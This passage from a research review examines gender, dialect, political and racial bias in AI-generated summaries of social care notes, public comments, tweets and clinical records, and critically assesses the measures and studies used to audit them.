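Neither program measures the tone of these summaries precisely. SiEBERT was trained on reviews and social media posts, and Regard on examples of prejudice about demographic groups. The correlation between their scores was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and as summaries got longer, Regard rated them as more positive and SiEBERT as more negative. Still, the result for Gemma was stable. In a check described in the appendices to his March 2025 working paper, which has the same title, Rickman drew 1,000 new samples from the notes and fitted the statistical model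 to each. Gemma's gap was significant at the 5% level in all 1,000 samples on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. For Llama 3, the figures were 40 and 32, slightly below the 50 expected by chance. BART and T5 fell in between, and the two programs gave opposite directions for BART's gap.

### Topics

To explain the difference in tone, Rickman counted terms on four themes. He used Llama 3 and Gemma to find phrases on each theme in the notes, then edited the results into lists. He used a chi-squared test to check whether the totals differed by more than chance would explain, and corrected for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

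| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma's first three differences were significant. Physical health terms were 4.7% more common for men than for women, or one extra term in every five or six summaries. Mental health terms were 8% more common for men. Longer summaries for men would not explain these gaps, because subjective terms, such as "angry" or "appropriate", were almost equally common for both. None of Llama 3's differences was significant, and its physical health counts for men and women are close enough to rule out a gap as large as Gemma's, if the test's assumptions hold.

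The test assumes that each word is an independent event, but a summary that mentions a fall will often mention a fracture too. This could make the results look more certain than they are. The test also doesn't account for the men's and women's notes being the same, which makes it more conservative than it needs to be. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The lists are crude. They match the beginnings of words, so "uti", for urinary tract infection, would also match "utilises". A more serious problem is that the physical health list includes "care needs", so the sentence "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" counts as a mention of physical health, though a care manager would learn nothing from it. Gemma used "needs" 447 more times for women than for men. If half of those were in the phrase "care needs", the gap in the remaining, more specific terms would be about 900 instead of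 674.

### Words

Rickman also compared how often every individual word appeared, which can reveal differences that nobody thought to put on a list. Because there were thousands of words to compare, he required two tests to agree. One was the chi-squared test on the totals, or Fisher's exact test for very rare words, again with a correction. The other was a regression that compared the counts within each note, allowing for the length limit. For Gemma, 34 words passed both tests, compared with 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. These are some of Gemma's:

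| Word | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The largest difference was in how Gemma opened its summaries, which no list of health terms would have caught. It often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has…"). Describing the document uses up space, and under a limit of 50 tokens it might leave no room for a health problem. If that were the main cause of the gap between women's and men's summaries, the gap should be widest in the shortest ones. Rickman found that the length limit did not significantly change the effect of gender on tone, which counts against this explanation, but a breakdown of the health terms by length would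 be a better test.

Gemma used both "able" and "unable" more often for men. This fits Rickman's conclusion that its language about men was more direct, so the figure for "unable" may not simply mean that Gemma made men sound more disabled. The figures for "disabled" are striking but rest on 19 uses in 7,404 summaries. Gemma summarised each version of a note six times, so those 19 uses could come from as few as three or four notes.

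BART's summaries described a decision as "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference is not statistically significant, but such wording can still matter in an individual case. In an example Rickman gives, only the woman's summary mentions her "unwise decisions about her care needs", and a social worker who read it might well treat her differently.

### Omission or invention

The paper sets sentences from paired summaries side by side. These three pairs are from Gemma:

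| Summary of the man | Summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |

The summaries in the first and third pairs differ in which facts they include. Those in the second differ in wording, but the vaguer wording also omits a fact, because a reader couldn't tell from "health complications" that the record mentioned delirium. Rickman chose these examples because the contrast was clear, so they don't show how common such differences were.

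If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, either the model left it out of the woman's or it invented it for the man. To check which, Rickman searched for 54 medical terms in every summary and its source note. In 18 of nearly 1.6 million possible cases (54 terms in each of 29,616 summaries), the summary contained a term that was not in the note. Eleven of these cases were about women and seven about men.

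The 1.6 million figure makes invention look rarer than it was, because most of those terms would never have come up in most summaries. The rate of about one invented diagnosis per 1,650 summaries is more informative. Even if Gemma had produced all 18 invented diagnoses, they could not account for the 674 extra physical health terms for men, and more of them were in summaries about women anyway. Omission is therefore the better explanation for the missing diagnoses. However, the search would not have caught unsupported reassurance, such as calling Mrs Smith "independent" when the note gave no grounds for it. That would also be an invention, and it could do her more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

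### How far the result can be trusted

Rickman ran each version once at each length, so he had no direct measure of the noise floor. The six lengths only partly substitute for repeated runs. BART's summaries had exactly the same average scores at 300 tokens as with no limit, which suggests that the same summaries were counted twice. Double counting could make a difference in one note look like a pattern. T5's use of "gardening" 25 times for men and never for women may be an example.

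The Llama 3 results are a better safeguard against mistaking random variation for a gender difference. Llama 3 summarised the same notes and went through the same tests, and its output also varies from run to run. If random variation could produce 34 differing words for Gemma, it should have produced at least a few for Llama 3, unless Gemma's output is much more variable. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic notes, created because he could not publish the real ones. Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health more for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant differences.

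The study is less informative about the tools that councils use. It tested small versions of Gemma and Llama 3, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), which could run on an ordinary graphics card in a secure environment. The notes were much shorter than a full care record and came from one authority. No one made a care decision from the summaries. Rickman argues, plausibly, that a manager might think a man with a "complex medical history" has greater needs than a woman whose summary leaves this out, but he did not test it.

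Rickman measured a label effect, because both versions of each note contained the same facts. This does not show whether Gemma widens or narrows the gap between social workers' notes about women and their notes about men. Researchers could settle that question with the same data by comparing the summaries of the 361 notes originally about women with those of the 256 originally about men, using the decomposition into inherited bias, content and label. The working paper provides part of the answer, as it reports that the two sets of original notes did not differ significantly in tone.

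### Google's reply and later models

The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025) opens by saying that tools used by more than half of England's councils play down women's health problems. The study does not support this, and later in the article Rickman says nobody knows which models the councils use. Google replied that its teams would examine the findings. It pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, and said it expected the third, by then the current one, to perform better. It also said it had never presented the model as suitable for medical use.

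Google's first point is fair, since a result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. But the expectation that a newer version will perform better still needs testing, and care summaries are an obvious use for a general model even if its maker has not recommended that use. Rickman's code is public, so Google or a council could run the same comparison on a newer version.

Rickman's repeat on synthetic notes used the same four models. He cites a study by Shan and colleagues in which Llama 3 also did better than Gemma on swapped prompts. But another study he cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia. Llama 3's good result may therefore not hold for other kinds of text, and an organisation that chose a model based on this study would still need to test it on its own notes.

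### Measures of who appears in a summary

There are tests of somewhat newer models, but they use news articles and different measures, which Steen and Markert devised. Their word-list score compares the share of gendered words that are female in the summaries with the share in the source texts. With two groups, it is the difference between the two shares:

$$\left|P_{\text{summaries}}(\text{female})-P_{\text{source}}(\text{female})\right|$$

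Earlier work had compared the summaries with an even split between men and women. To show why this misleads, Steen and Markert built crude summarisers with known biases and ran them on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where about a third of the gendered words were female. One summariser picked three sentences at random. Another favoured sentences about men in sports articles and about women in family articles. Measured against an even split, the random summariser had a bias score of 0.15 and the stereotyping one 0.02, which wrongly made the random one look more biased. Measured against the source articles, their scores were 0.02 and 0.10 respectively.

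Even the corrected score can indicate gender bias when a summariser only favours certain topics. A third summariser ignored gender but took more sentences from sports articles than from family articles, and it scored 0.14, worse than the sexist one. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions cover the same topics.

The inclusion score measures whether people of one gender are more likely to appear in the summary. If $p_1$ is the share of people in the source who appear in the summary for the group that appears more often, and $p_2$ is the share for the other group, the score is

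$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}-1$$

A score of 0 means that the shares are equal. The score for unsupported content covers only people the model invented. It is $|q-0.5|$, where $q$ is the share of them who are female, and it ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when all the invented people have the same gender.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a set of fairness tests for different uses of AI, applied these three measures to eight models. Each model wrote one-sentence summaries of 683 news articles, once with everyone in the article male and once with everyone female.

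| Model | Word list | Inclusion | Unsupported people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |

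The inclusion scores are all small. The highest, o4-mini's 0.088, would result if 52% of one gender and 50% of the other appeared in the summaries. With 683 pairs, differences of that size could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's word-list score is harder to dismiss. The source texts were balanced, so 0.126 means roughly 63% of the gendered words in its summaries belonged to one gender.

The last column measures gender imbalance among the people a model invents, but Mekky and colleagues describe it as a rate of invented names and conclude that Claude 4 struggles with invention. By Steen and Markert's formula, Claude 4's score of 0.500 means that all the people it invented had the same gender, and it could have invented only one. A model that invents a single person always scores 0.5, while one that invents ten, with each equally likely to be male or female, scores 0.12 on average. A model can therefore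 get a worse score because it invented very few people. HALF scores each model relative to the other seven on each measure and averages the results, which gave Claude 4 an overall rating of 0.43 out of 1 for summarisation, compared with 0.56 if the last column were excluded.

These scores are of little use for judging care summaries. A pen portrait is about one person, who will appear in nearly every summary, so a model could leave out all of Mrs Smith's diagnoses and still have a perfect inclusion score. The measures would be more useful for files that involve several people, such as a child protection record in which a summary might mention the mother more often than the father. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good summary. In Steen and Markert's simulation, a program that copied the first three sentences of each article had a corrected word-list score of 0.00.

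Their fourth measure, distinguishability, is better suited to care notes, though HALF does not use it. The auditor replaces names and pronouns with neutral ones, then checks whether each summary is more similar, on average, to other summaries for the same gender than to those for the other gender. If a share $A$ of the summaries pass this check, the score is $2A-1$, so 0 means that gender can't be detected from the summaries and 1 means that it always can. The measure requires several summaries of each version of a note. It can detect a difference that nobody anticipated, but it can't show what the difference is or whether it is harmful.

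### Measures of which facts survive

Another approach is to list the facts that a good summary should contain and count how many are there. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, did this for mentions of age in medical research. They asked three models to summarise the studies behind 44 published reviews, of which 14 were about adults under 60, 15 about children and 15 about older people. They compared the results with the reviews' own abstracts, using what they call a Demographic Salience Score. With the weights they chose, it comes to

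$$\text{DSS}=\text{retention}-(\text{unsupported}+\text{excess length})$$

with a minimum of 0. Retention is the share of the age descriptions in the published abstract, such as "community-dwelling older adults", that the model's summary keeps. The other two terms are penalties for descriptions that don't match any in the abstract and for writing too much.

All three models kept a smaller share of the descriptions of adults under 60 than of children or older people. GPT-4.1 nano kept 81% for adults under 60, 84% for children and 92% for older people. Longformer, an older model designed for long documents, kept 45%, 91% and 95%, respectively. Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 nano then kept only 62% of the descriptions of adults under 60. The third model, Qwen 2.5, kept 93%, up from 78%, but its summaries also contained more unsupported descriptions.

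This is not evidence that the models are biased against adults under 60. Each age group had a different set of reviews, and the significance tests compared the models within each age group, not the age groups with one another. Researchers may also describe adults' ages less prominently than those of children or older people, which would make the descriptions easier to lose. The scoring uses the published abstract as its standard, so an age group that a summary correctly reports from one of the studies counts as unsupported if the abstract left it out. The paper defines the penalty for unsupported content as a proportion, which cannot exceed 1, but reports a value of 2.06 for one set of Qwen's summaries, so the published formula cannot be exactly what the team calculated.

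The single score also combines retention and unsupported content, which an auditor most needs to see separately. A model that keeps 90% of the facts but incurs a 0.4 penalty for unsupported content gets the same score as one that keeps 50% and adds nothing unsupported.

### Choosing measures for a care summary

The summaries of Mr and Mrs Hughes show how much the choice of measure matters. His included the falls, and hers opened with her statement that she was coping. A sentiment program would probably rate hers as more positive. The inclusion score would be 0, since both people appear. His contains two terms from Rickman's physical health list ("falls" and "personal care"), and hers contains one ("mobility"). But if hers had read "Mrs Hughes has care needs and mobility problems", the counts would have been equal.

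A simple count of facts also barely shows the difference. The note contained five facts: the falls, the help with washing, the stairs, the daughter's visits and the statement about coping. His summary kept three. Hers kept two, or three if "some mobility problems" counts as the stairs. The difference becomes obvious only when the auditor separates signs of need from signs of support. His summary kept all three signs of need and neither sign of support, while hers kept at most one sign of need and both signs of support.

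The main measure for a care summary should therefore be the share of needs it keeps, with the share of supports reported separately. Someone who knows care work should list the needs and supports in the source note before seeing any summaries, and decide whether a vague phrase counts as keeping a fact. With 196 notes, two versions of each, five runs per version and five facts per note, there are 9,800 facts to check. Software could do most of the checking if people review a sample with the titles and pronouns masked.

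Word counts take very little effort in comparison and are worth running on every summary, because they can catch patterns that a list of care needs would miss, such as Gemma's repeated use of "the text describes" in summaries about women. Sentiment scores also take little effort, but they are useful only for signaling that something may be wrong.

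## Summaries of many people's words: majority and minority views

A care summary condenses what one professional wrote about one person. When a council summarises consultation replies or an employer summarises staff feedback, the source text comes from many people, and the groups to compare are groups of writers. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) note that at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments on proposed rules. Amplification is simple to define here because an auditor can compare a group's share of the comments with its share of the summary.

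### A five-point summary of 100 comments

Suppose 70 younger and 30 older residents comment on a plan to close a road, and a tool summarizes their comments in five points. For simplicity, each point reflects only one group's comments.

| Points, younger to older | Younger residents' share of the summary | Change from their 70% of comments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | +30 points |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | +10 points |
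| 3 to 2 | 60% | −10 points |

An exact match would need 3.5 points for the younger residents and 1.5 for the older ones. Each of the five points is 20% of the summary, so the closest split may be off by as much as 10 percentage points. A ten-point summary could match the comments exactly with a 7 to 3 split.

A tool can still get the proportions right on average by writing 4 to 1 half of the time and 3 to 2 the other half. If it always writes 4 to 1, it amplifies the majority by 10 percentage points in every consultation with this split, although nobody could object much to any one summary. Even a tool that picked five comments at random would leave out older residents completely in 16% of its summaries and give them more points than younger residents in another 16%. An auditor therefore needs many summaries, from repeated runs and preferably from many consultations.

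A group's share of the comments depends on whether one counts people or distinct texts. One US proceeding in 2017 drew about 25 million comments, many of them written from campaign templates, and Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before analysing them. If 60 of the 70 younger residents had sent the same letter, the younger group would have contributed only 11 of the distinct texts, or 27%. The auditor should decide which to count before looking at any summaries.

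### Proportional and equal representation

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two main standards. Proportional representation gives each group the same share of the summary as it has of the input, here 70% and 30%. Equal representation gives every group the same share, however many comments it sent. The paper does not recommend one over the other.

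Proportional representation suits readers who use a summary to judge how common a view is. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) gives the example of an opinion that 90% of people hold and 10% reject. Giving both sides equal space would badly mislead readers about public opinion.

Equal representation makes more sense when the number of people who hold a view is weak evidence of its merits, as with two sides in a dispute, or when a group had less chance to comment. It can also preserve information that only one group has. In a collection of tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, women mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath, while men did not. A drug regulator would want to know about those symptoms even if women had written few of the tweets. But as *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) points out, equal shares may be impossible when the input is very uneven.

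A written summary can avoid some of this conflict by stating how many people hold each view. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that language models can use words such as "most" and "a few". A summary could give each side two sentences and say that 70 people took one view and 30 the other.

Auditors who choose the proportional standard still need a tolerance, and similar-sounding rules can give different results. Dash and colleagues borrow one from US employment policy, under which a group is under-represented if its selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. A five-point summary split 4 to 1 between younger and older residents selects 5.7% of the younger residents' comments and 3.3% of the older residents', so the older residents are under-represented. A 3 to 2 split selects 4.3% and 6.7%, so the younger residents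 are under-represented. No five-point summary of these comments can pass. Another rule requires each group's share of the summary to be at least 80% of its share of the input. Under that rule, a 3 to 2 split passes but a 4 to 1 split fails.

A third standard is based on agreement instead of identity. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies a principle called justified representation. When a summary of $n$ people's comments has room for $k$ points, any group of at least $n/k$ people who agree deserves some representation. In this example, that means 20 people. If 20 older residents all say the closure would cut off their bus to the hospital, a summary that leaves this out breaks the rule. The rule would not entitle 30 older residents with 30 unrelated complaints to representation.

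### Early studies of selected tweets

The first studies used extractive summarisers, which copy whole items from the input, so every item in the summary has a known author. Dash and colleagues ran eight of them on three collections of tweets, selecting 50 tweets per collection each time. Women wrote 62% of the tweets about Claritin and between 54% and 70% of those selected, depending on the algorithm. They wrote 56% of the tweets about the #MeToo movement and between 40% and 68% of those selected. One algorithm, LSA, selected the highest share of tweets by women in the Claritin collection and the lowest in the #MeToo collection. In the third collection, about the 2016 US election, 7% of the tweets were neutral. One algorithm selected none of these, while neutral tweets made up 12% of another's summary.

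These results show that a summariser may not preserve each group's share, but they are weak evidence that it systematically favours one group. Picking 50 Claritin tweets at random would shift women's share by 7 points or more about three times in ten. Only LSA's 16-point drop for #MeToo stands out, and the largest of 16 results can look unusual by chance.

*Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) likewise found that no standard algorithm was consistently unbiased between dialects. It suggests that scoring posts by word frequency may be one cause. A spelling found in only one dialect will be rarer in a mixed collection, which could lower the scores of posts that contain it.

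### Tracing a sentence to its authors

A language model rewrites and merges comments, so an auditor has to work out whose views each sentence reflects. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses three automatic methods. The simplest credits each word in the summary to every group that used it. The other two use neural networks to score how well the whole summary matches each group's text, then convert the scores into a share for each group.

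Li and colleagues instead split the summary into statements of a single fact. For each comment, another model estimates the probability that the comment implies the statement. One statement can then reflect many comments from both groups, which matters because comments repeat each other. Suppose 67% of a hotel's reviews are positive and mostly praise the same two things, while the negative ones raise four different complaints. A strictly proportional summary would have to repeat the praise. Their measure, Equal Coverage, avoids this:

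$$EC=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|p-p_k\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $p_k$ is the average probability that a comment from group $k$ supports a statement in the summary, and $p$ is the same average over all comments. A score of 0 means the summary is fair by this measure. If the average statement reflected 12% of the younger residents' comments and 8% of the older residents', $p$ would be 10.8% and the score would be 2 percentage points. In 25 cases where Equal Coverage and a proportional measure disagreed, human readers agreed with Equal Coverage 17 times. Li and colleagues report this result as statistically significant, but a simple coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.11.

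Errors in tracing can hide amplification or make it appear where there is none. If the software credits one point in five to the wrong group, a summary that gives the majority 80% will appear to give it 68%, close to the correct 70%. If the software instead credits the majority's points correctly but fails to recognise a third of the minority's, a proportional summary will appear to give the majority 78%. Li and colleagues could not check how accurate their own tracing was for tweets and reviews, because no suitable test data existed.

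The choice of method can change the result. Zhang and colleagues scored the same GPT-3.5 summaries of Yelp reviews by three methods and found 21%, 36% and 64% of them unfair, respectively. They conclude that summaries written by people are even less fair than the model's, but on the Yelp reviews this holds only for the first two methods. By the third, 56% of the human summaries were unfair, compared with 64% of the model's.

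Auditing is easier if the tool can cite the comments behind each point by number. Reviewers can then check a sample of the citations without knowing which group wrote the comments. They also need to look for relevant comments that the tool failed to cite.

### Results for gender and dialect

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on several kinds of text, including the Claritin tweets. Depending on the model, between 62% and 68% of the Claritin summaries gave one gender less than 80% of its share of the input, averaged over the three tracing methods. But GPT-3.5, which they examined more closely, under-represented women and men about equally often, so it showed no consistent bias against either gender.

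The order of the tweets made a large difference to how evenly summaries represented different dialects. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had seven models write five-sentence summaries of sets of 90 tweets, with 30 each in African-American English, what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language, and White-aligned language. They measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The gap between the best- and worst-represented groups averaged 0.09 to 0.14 when the tweets were sorted by group, usually in favour of the group that came first, and 0.04 when they were shuffled. A council that sorts replies by neighbourhood before summarising them could create the same problem, and could easily shuffle them instead.

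Shuffling the tweets did not help with every model. Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 0.05 or 0.06 whatever the order, and its summaries were always closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from those in African-American English. Claude may have left out more of what the African-American English tweets said, or it may have rewritten everyone's views in standard English, which would lower the similarity even if the content was complete. The score doesn't show which happened, so someone would have to compare the views in the summaries with those in the tweets.

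### Results for political views and other opinions

Most other studies group authors by their opinions. Li and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that models favour a majority. They report how six models summarised sets of product reviews in which one sentiment dominated. All six over-represented negative reviews when most were negative, and five over-represented positive reviews when most were positive, but by much less.

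The 2025 study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI has changed people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well summaries by various language models captured each opinion. Scores for people who felt they were in a minority were up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Scores for randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

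So the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show amplification, because even a perfectly proportional summary captures a typical opinion better than a rare one. Some people who felt they were in a minority also wrote vague answers, such as saying they were not sure, and these are harder to match to any summary.

#### Restating the input as frequencies

One possible remedy is to make the model count opinions before summarizing them. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked models to work out how many reviews were positive or negative, then write a balanced summary reflecting those frequencies. The idea comes from research showing that people reason better about frequencies such as "7 out of 10" than about abstract probabilities. *REFER* tested five models on 900 sets of product reviews and 900 sets of political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were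 split 75 to 25 in either direction.

For reviews, adding the counting step to a plain request increased the share of unfair summaries for four of the five models. But adding it to a request to think step by step reduced that share for all but the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, which in one example skipped the counting. The reductions were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, from 55% to 58% before the step was added. Giving the models the true counts worked best, and an organisation that asks respondents for their age or sex already has those counts.

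The figures for political tweets are harder to interpret. With nearly every model and prompt, about 66.7% of the summaries counted as unfair. Two thirds of the input sets had more tweets from one side than the other, so we would expect this figure if the tracing method attributed half of every summary to each side. Either the models wrote evenly split summaries, which would underrepresent the majority instead of amplifying it, or the method barely distinguished the two sides.

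#### Political slant in news summaries

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise 742 news articles about 181 events, each covered by left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. They measured the share of neutral sentences, how equally the summary represented the three leanings, how closely it matched their proportions in the input, how many named people, organisations and places it kept, and whether its sentiment towards the most frequently named ones matched the articles'.

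The mid-sized models Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) did best overall in their families. Li and colleagues, using Equal Coverage on mostly older models, had found that larger models were generally fairer in five of six families. Because these findings differ, size is a poor basis for choosing a summariser.

When the input had equal numbers of left, centrist and right articles, the summaries were only 4% to 22% centrist by the team's measure, instead of 33%. That measure comes from a classifier that judges the summary's wording, while the articles' labels come from their publishers. If the classifier also rated many of the centrist articles as left or right, it would account for part of the shortfall. Running it on the source articles would show whether it does.

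The team tried four prompts designed to reduce bias, and had the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries. Neither method improved the summaries much on sentiment towards named entities, and the prompts made them mention fewer of the names in the articles. A summary of a consultation could give objectors their correct share of the space and still understate their criticism of a named developer, so an auditor should check sentiment separately from the shares.

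### Whether the political results apply to demographic groups

The effect of a length limit and the problems with tracing apply to any kind of group, because they do not depend on what distinguishes the people being summarized. The direction of a bias, however, can differ from one kind of group to another. A shortage of centrist views in news summaries is not evidence of whether a tool will under-represent women or older people.

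A political group is defined by its opinions, which a model can read in the text, but women and men often say the same things, and a comment may not show its author's gender. A tool could still under-represent women because they raise different subjects or write in a different style, as in the study of social media recommendations by Pagan and colleagues. The auditor can keep each author's group in a separate file, matched to the comments by number, so that the tool does not receive it.

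If the tool does receive group labels, for example because each comment begins "Woman, 72", the auditor can swap the labels between comments and leave the text unchanged. The tool should still select the same five points. If it includes the hospital bus when those comments are labeled as coming from younger people but omits it when they are labeled as coming from older people, the labels are affecting the selection.

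## When the source notes are already slanted: clinical records

Clinicians' notes cast doubt on patients from some groups more often than others, and a tool that summarises the notes can preserve, narrow or widen that gap. Tests that use matched pairs of notes, identical except for the patient's demographics, can't show which of these happens because the gap is absent from their inputs.

### The gap in the notes

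*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,065,081 notes that 12,027 clinicians in one US health system wrote about 1.5 million patients. The team trained software to find phrases that undermine a patient's credibility. Some cast doubt on the patient's honesty, such as "claims", "insists" and "malingering". Others cast doubt on the patient's ability to give an account, mainly "poor historian", medical shorthand for someone who can't describe their history clearly. The software accounts for context, so "he insists he has stopped drinking" counts but "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not.

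Only 0.82% of the notes contained such a phrase. By the paper's counts, the figure was 1.09% for Black patients and 0.72% for White patients. (One of its tables instead gives 1.18% and 0.76%.) After adjusting for age, insurance, diagnoses of mental illness and addiction, hospital department and other factors, Beach and colleagues found that, compared with White patients, the odds of a note containing such a phrase were 29% higher for Black patients, 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients.

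An auditor of a summariser needs the unadjusted gap, because the tool receives the notes as they are. The adjusted gap helps show whether clinicians write differently about similar patients. Neither figure proves that a particular phrase is unfair, since a doctor sometimes has good reason to doubt a patient's account.

An audit's result depends heavily on which phrases it searches for. Beach and colleagues found that nearly every phrase was more common for Black patients, but phrases about seeking drugs were less common. They suspect that clinicians avoid these because they know the stereotype. An auditor who searched only for the most notorious phrases could therefore find a gap in the opposite direction. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* used a much broader list and found doubt in most of 54,936 hospital admission notes, again more often for Black patients.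 Its discussion treats even "denies" and "complains" as possible signs of doubt, though doctors have used both routinely for nearly 200 years.

The gap by insurance type may be larger than the gap by race. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) searched a public database of hospital records for stigmatising labels. The labels were 1.16 times as frequent in the charts of Black patients and 2.46 times as frequent in the charts of patients with government-run insurance. Nurses and social workers also used such labels at higher rates, and Beach and colleagues did not study notes from either profession.

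Records can also be slanted in a patient's favour. In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds than White patients of having stigmatising language in their notes, but also higher odds of having language that respected their preferences. A tool that removed every evaluative phrase would remove both kinds, so an auditor should count them separately.

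### From single notes to whole files

A summariser often reads many notes at once, which makes the input gap larger than it is in single notes. If a share $p$ of notes contain a doubting phrase, and the notes are independent of one another, the share of files with at least one such phrase is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of notes in the file. With the rates from Beach and colleagues, a file of 10 notes would contain such a phrase for 10.4% of Black patients and 7.0% of White patients. For a file of 50 notes, the figures would be 42% and 30%. A gap of 0.37 points has become one of 12 points before the tool has done anything.

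The real figures are probably lower, because doubting phrases tend to cluster in the same patients' files. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, so a single "poor historian" can reappear for years. The auditor should still measure the input gap on whole files. Otherwise, a gap caused by the number of notes will look like an effect of the tool.

### How slanted wording affects a model's decisions

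If a doubting phrase survives into a summary, it may influence whoever reads it next, and that reader may be another model. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note about an invented patient with each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The team then replaced up to 21 passages in each note with slanted ones, seven of each type:

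| Type of slant | Neutral wording | Slanted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "Based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "Based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

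Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine had 1, 4 or 7 slanted passages of a single type, and five had 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 slanted passages of mixed types. Vital signs and laboratory results were the same in every version. The team made 128 variants of each version with different names, ages, genders and races. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so their variants differed in sexual orientation instead of race. Each model received 1,920 requests for each condition.

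The models chose one of four treatments, which the team scored 0 for the least intensive, 50 for each of the middle two and 100 for the most intensive. For the patient with sickle cell disease, the options ranged from ketorolac, which is not an opioid, to 4 milligrams of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. More treatment is not always better, but the best choice should not depend on whether the doctor wrote "has" or "is insisting".

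All nine models tended to recommend less intensive care when the notes were slanted. A single slanted passage produced a statistically significant change, and the scores fell further as more were added. Passages expressing doubt lowered the scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, possibly because no laboratory test confirms the condition and the models had little other evidence to use. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their recommendations most and GLM-5 least.

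Huang and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about clinicians' attitudes, with questions such as how much they respect the patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate. Every model gave worse ratings for every condition when the notes were slanted, even where the choice of treatment barely changed. An audit that checks only decisions could therefore miss an effect that would appear when a model describes the patient in a summary.

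#### Were the clinical facts really the same?

The notes contained identical measurements but differed in some of the context. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man has difficulty getting to an appointment because he must push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The slanted note mentions the three blocks but doesn't give them as the reason he "no-showed". It also replaces his "8–10 pain crises per year" with a description of him visiting the emergency department "frequently". The neutral cirrhosis note describes a man as abstinent for 18 months, but in the slanted version he "claims" to have been, which would matter to anyone considering him for a liver transplant.

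The experiment is realistic because real slanted notes also leave out context. But it can't separate the effect of a hostile tone from the effect of missing or less certain information. An auditor could separate the two with a third version of the note that keeps every fact and explanation and changes only the verbs, for example from "reports" to "insists".

#### Slanted wording compared with demographic labels

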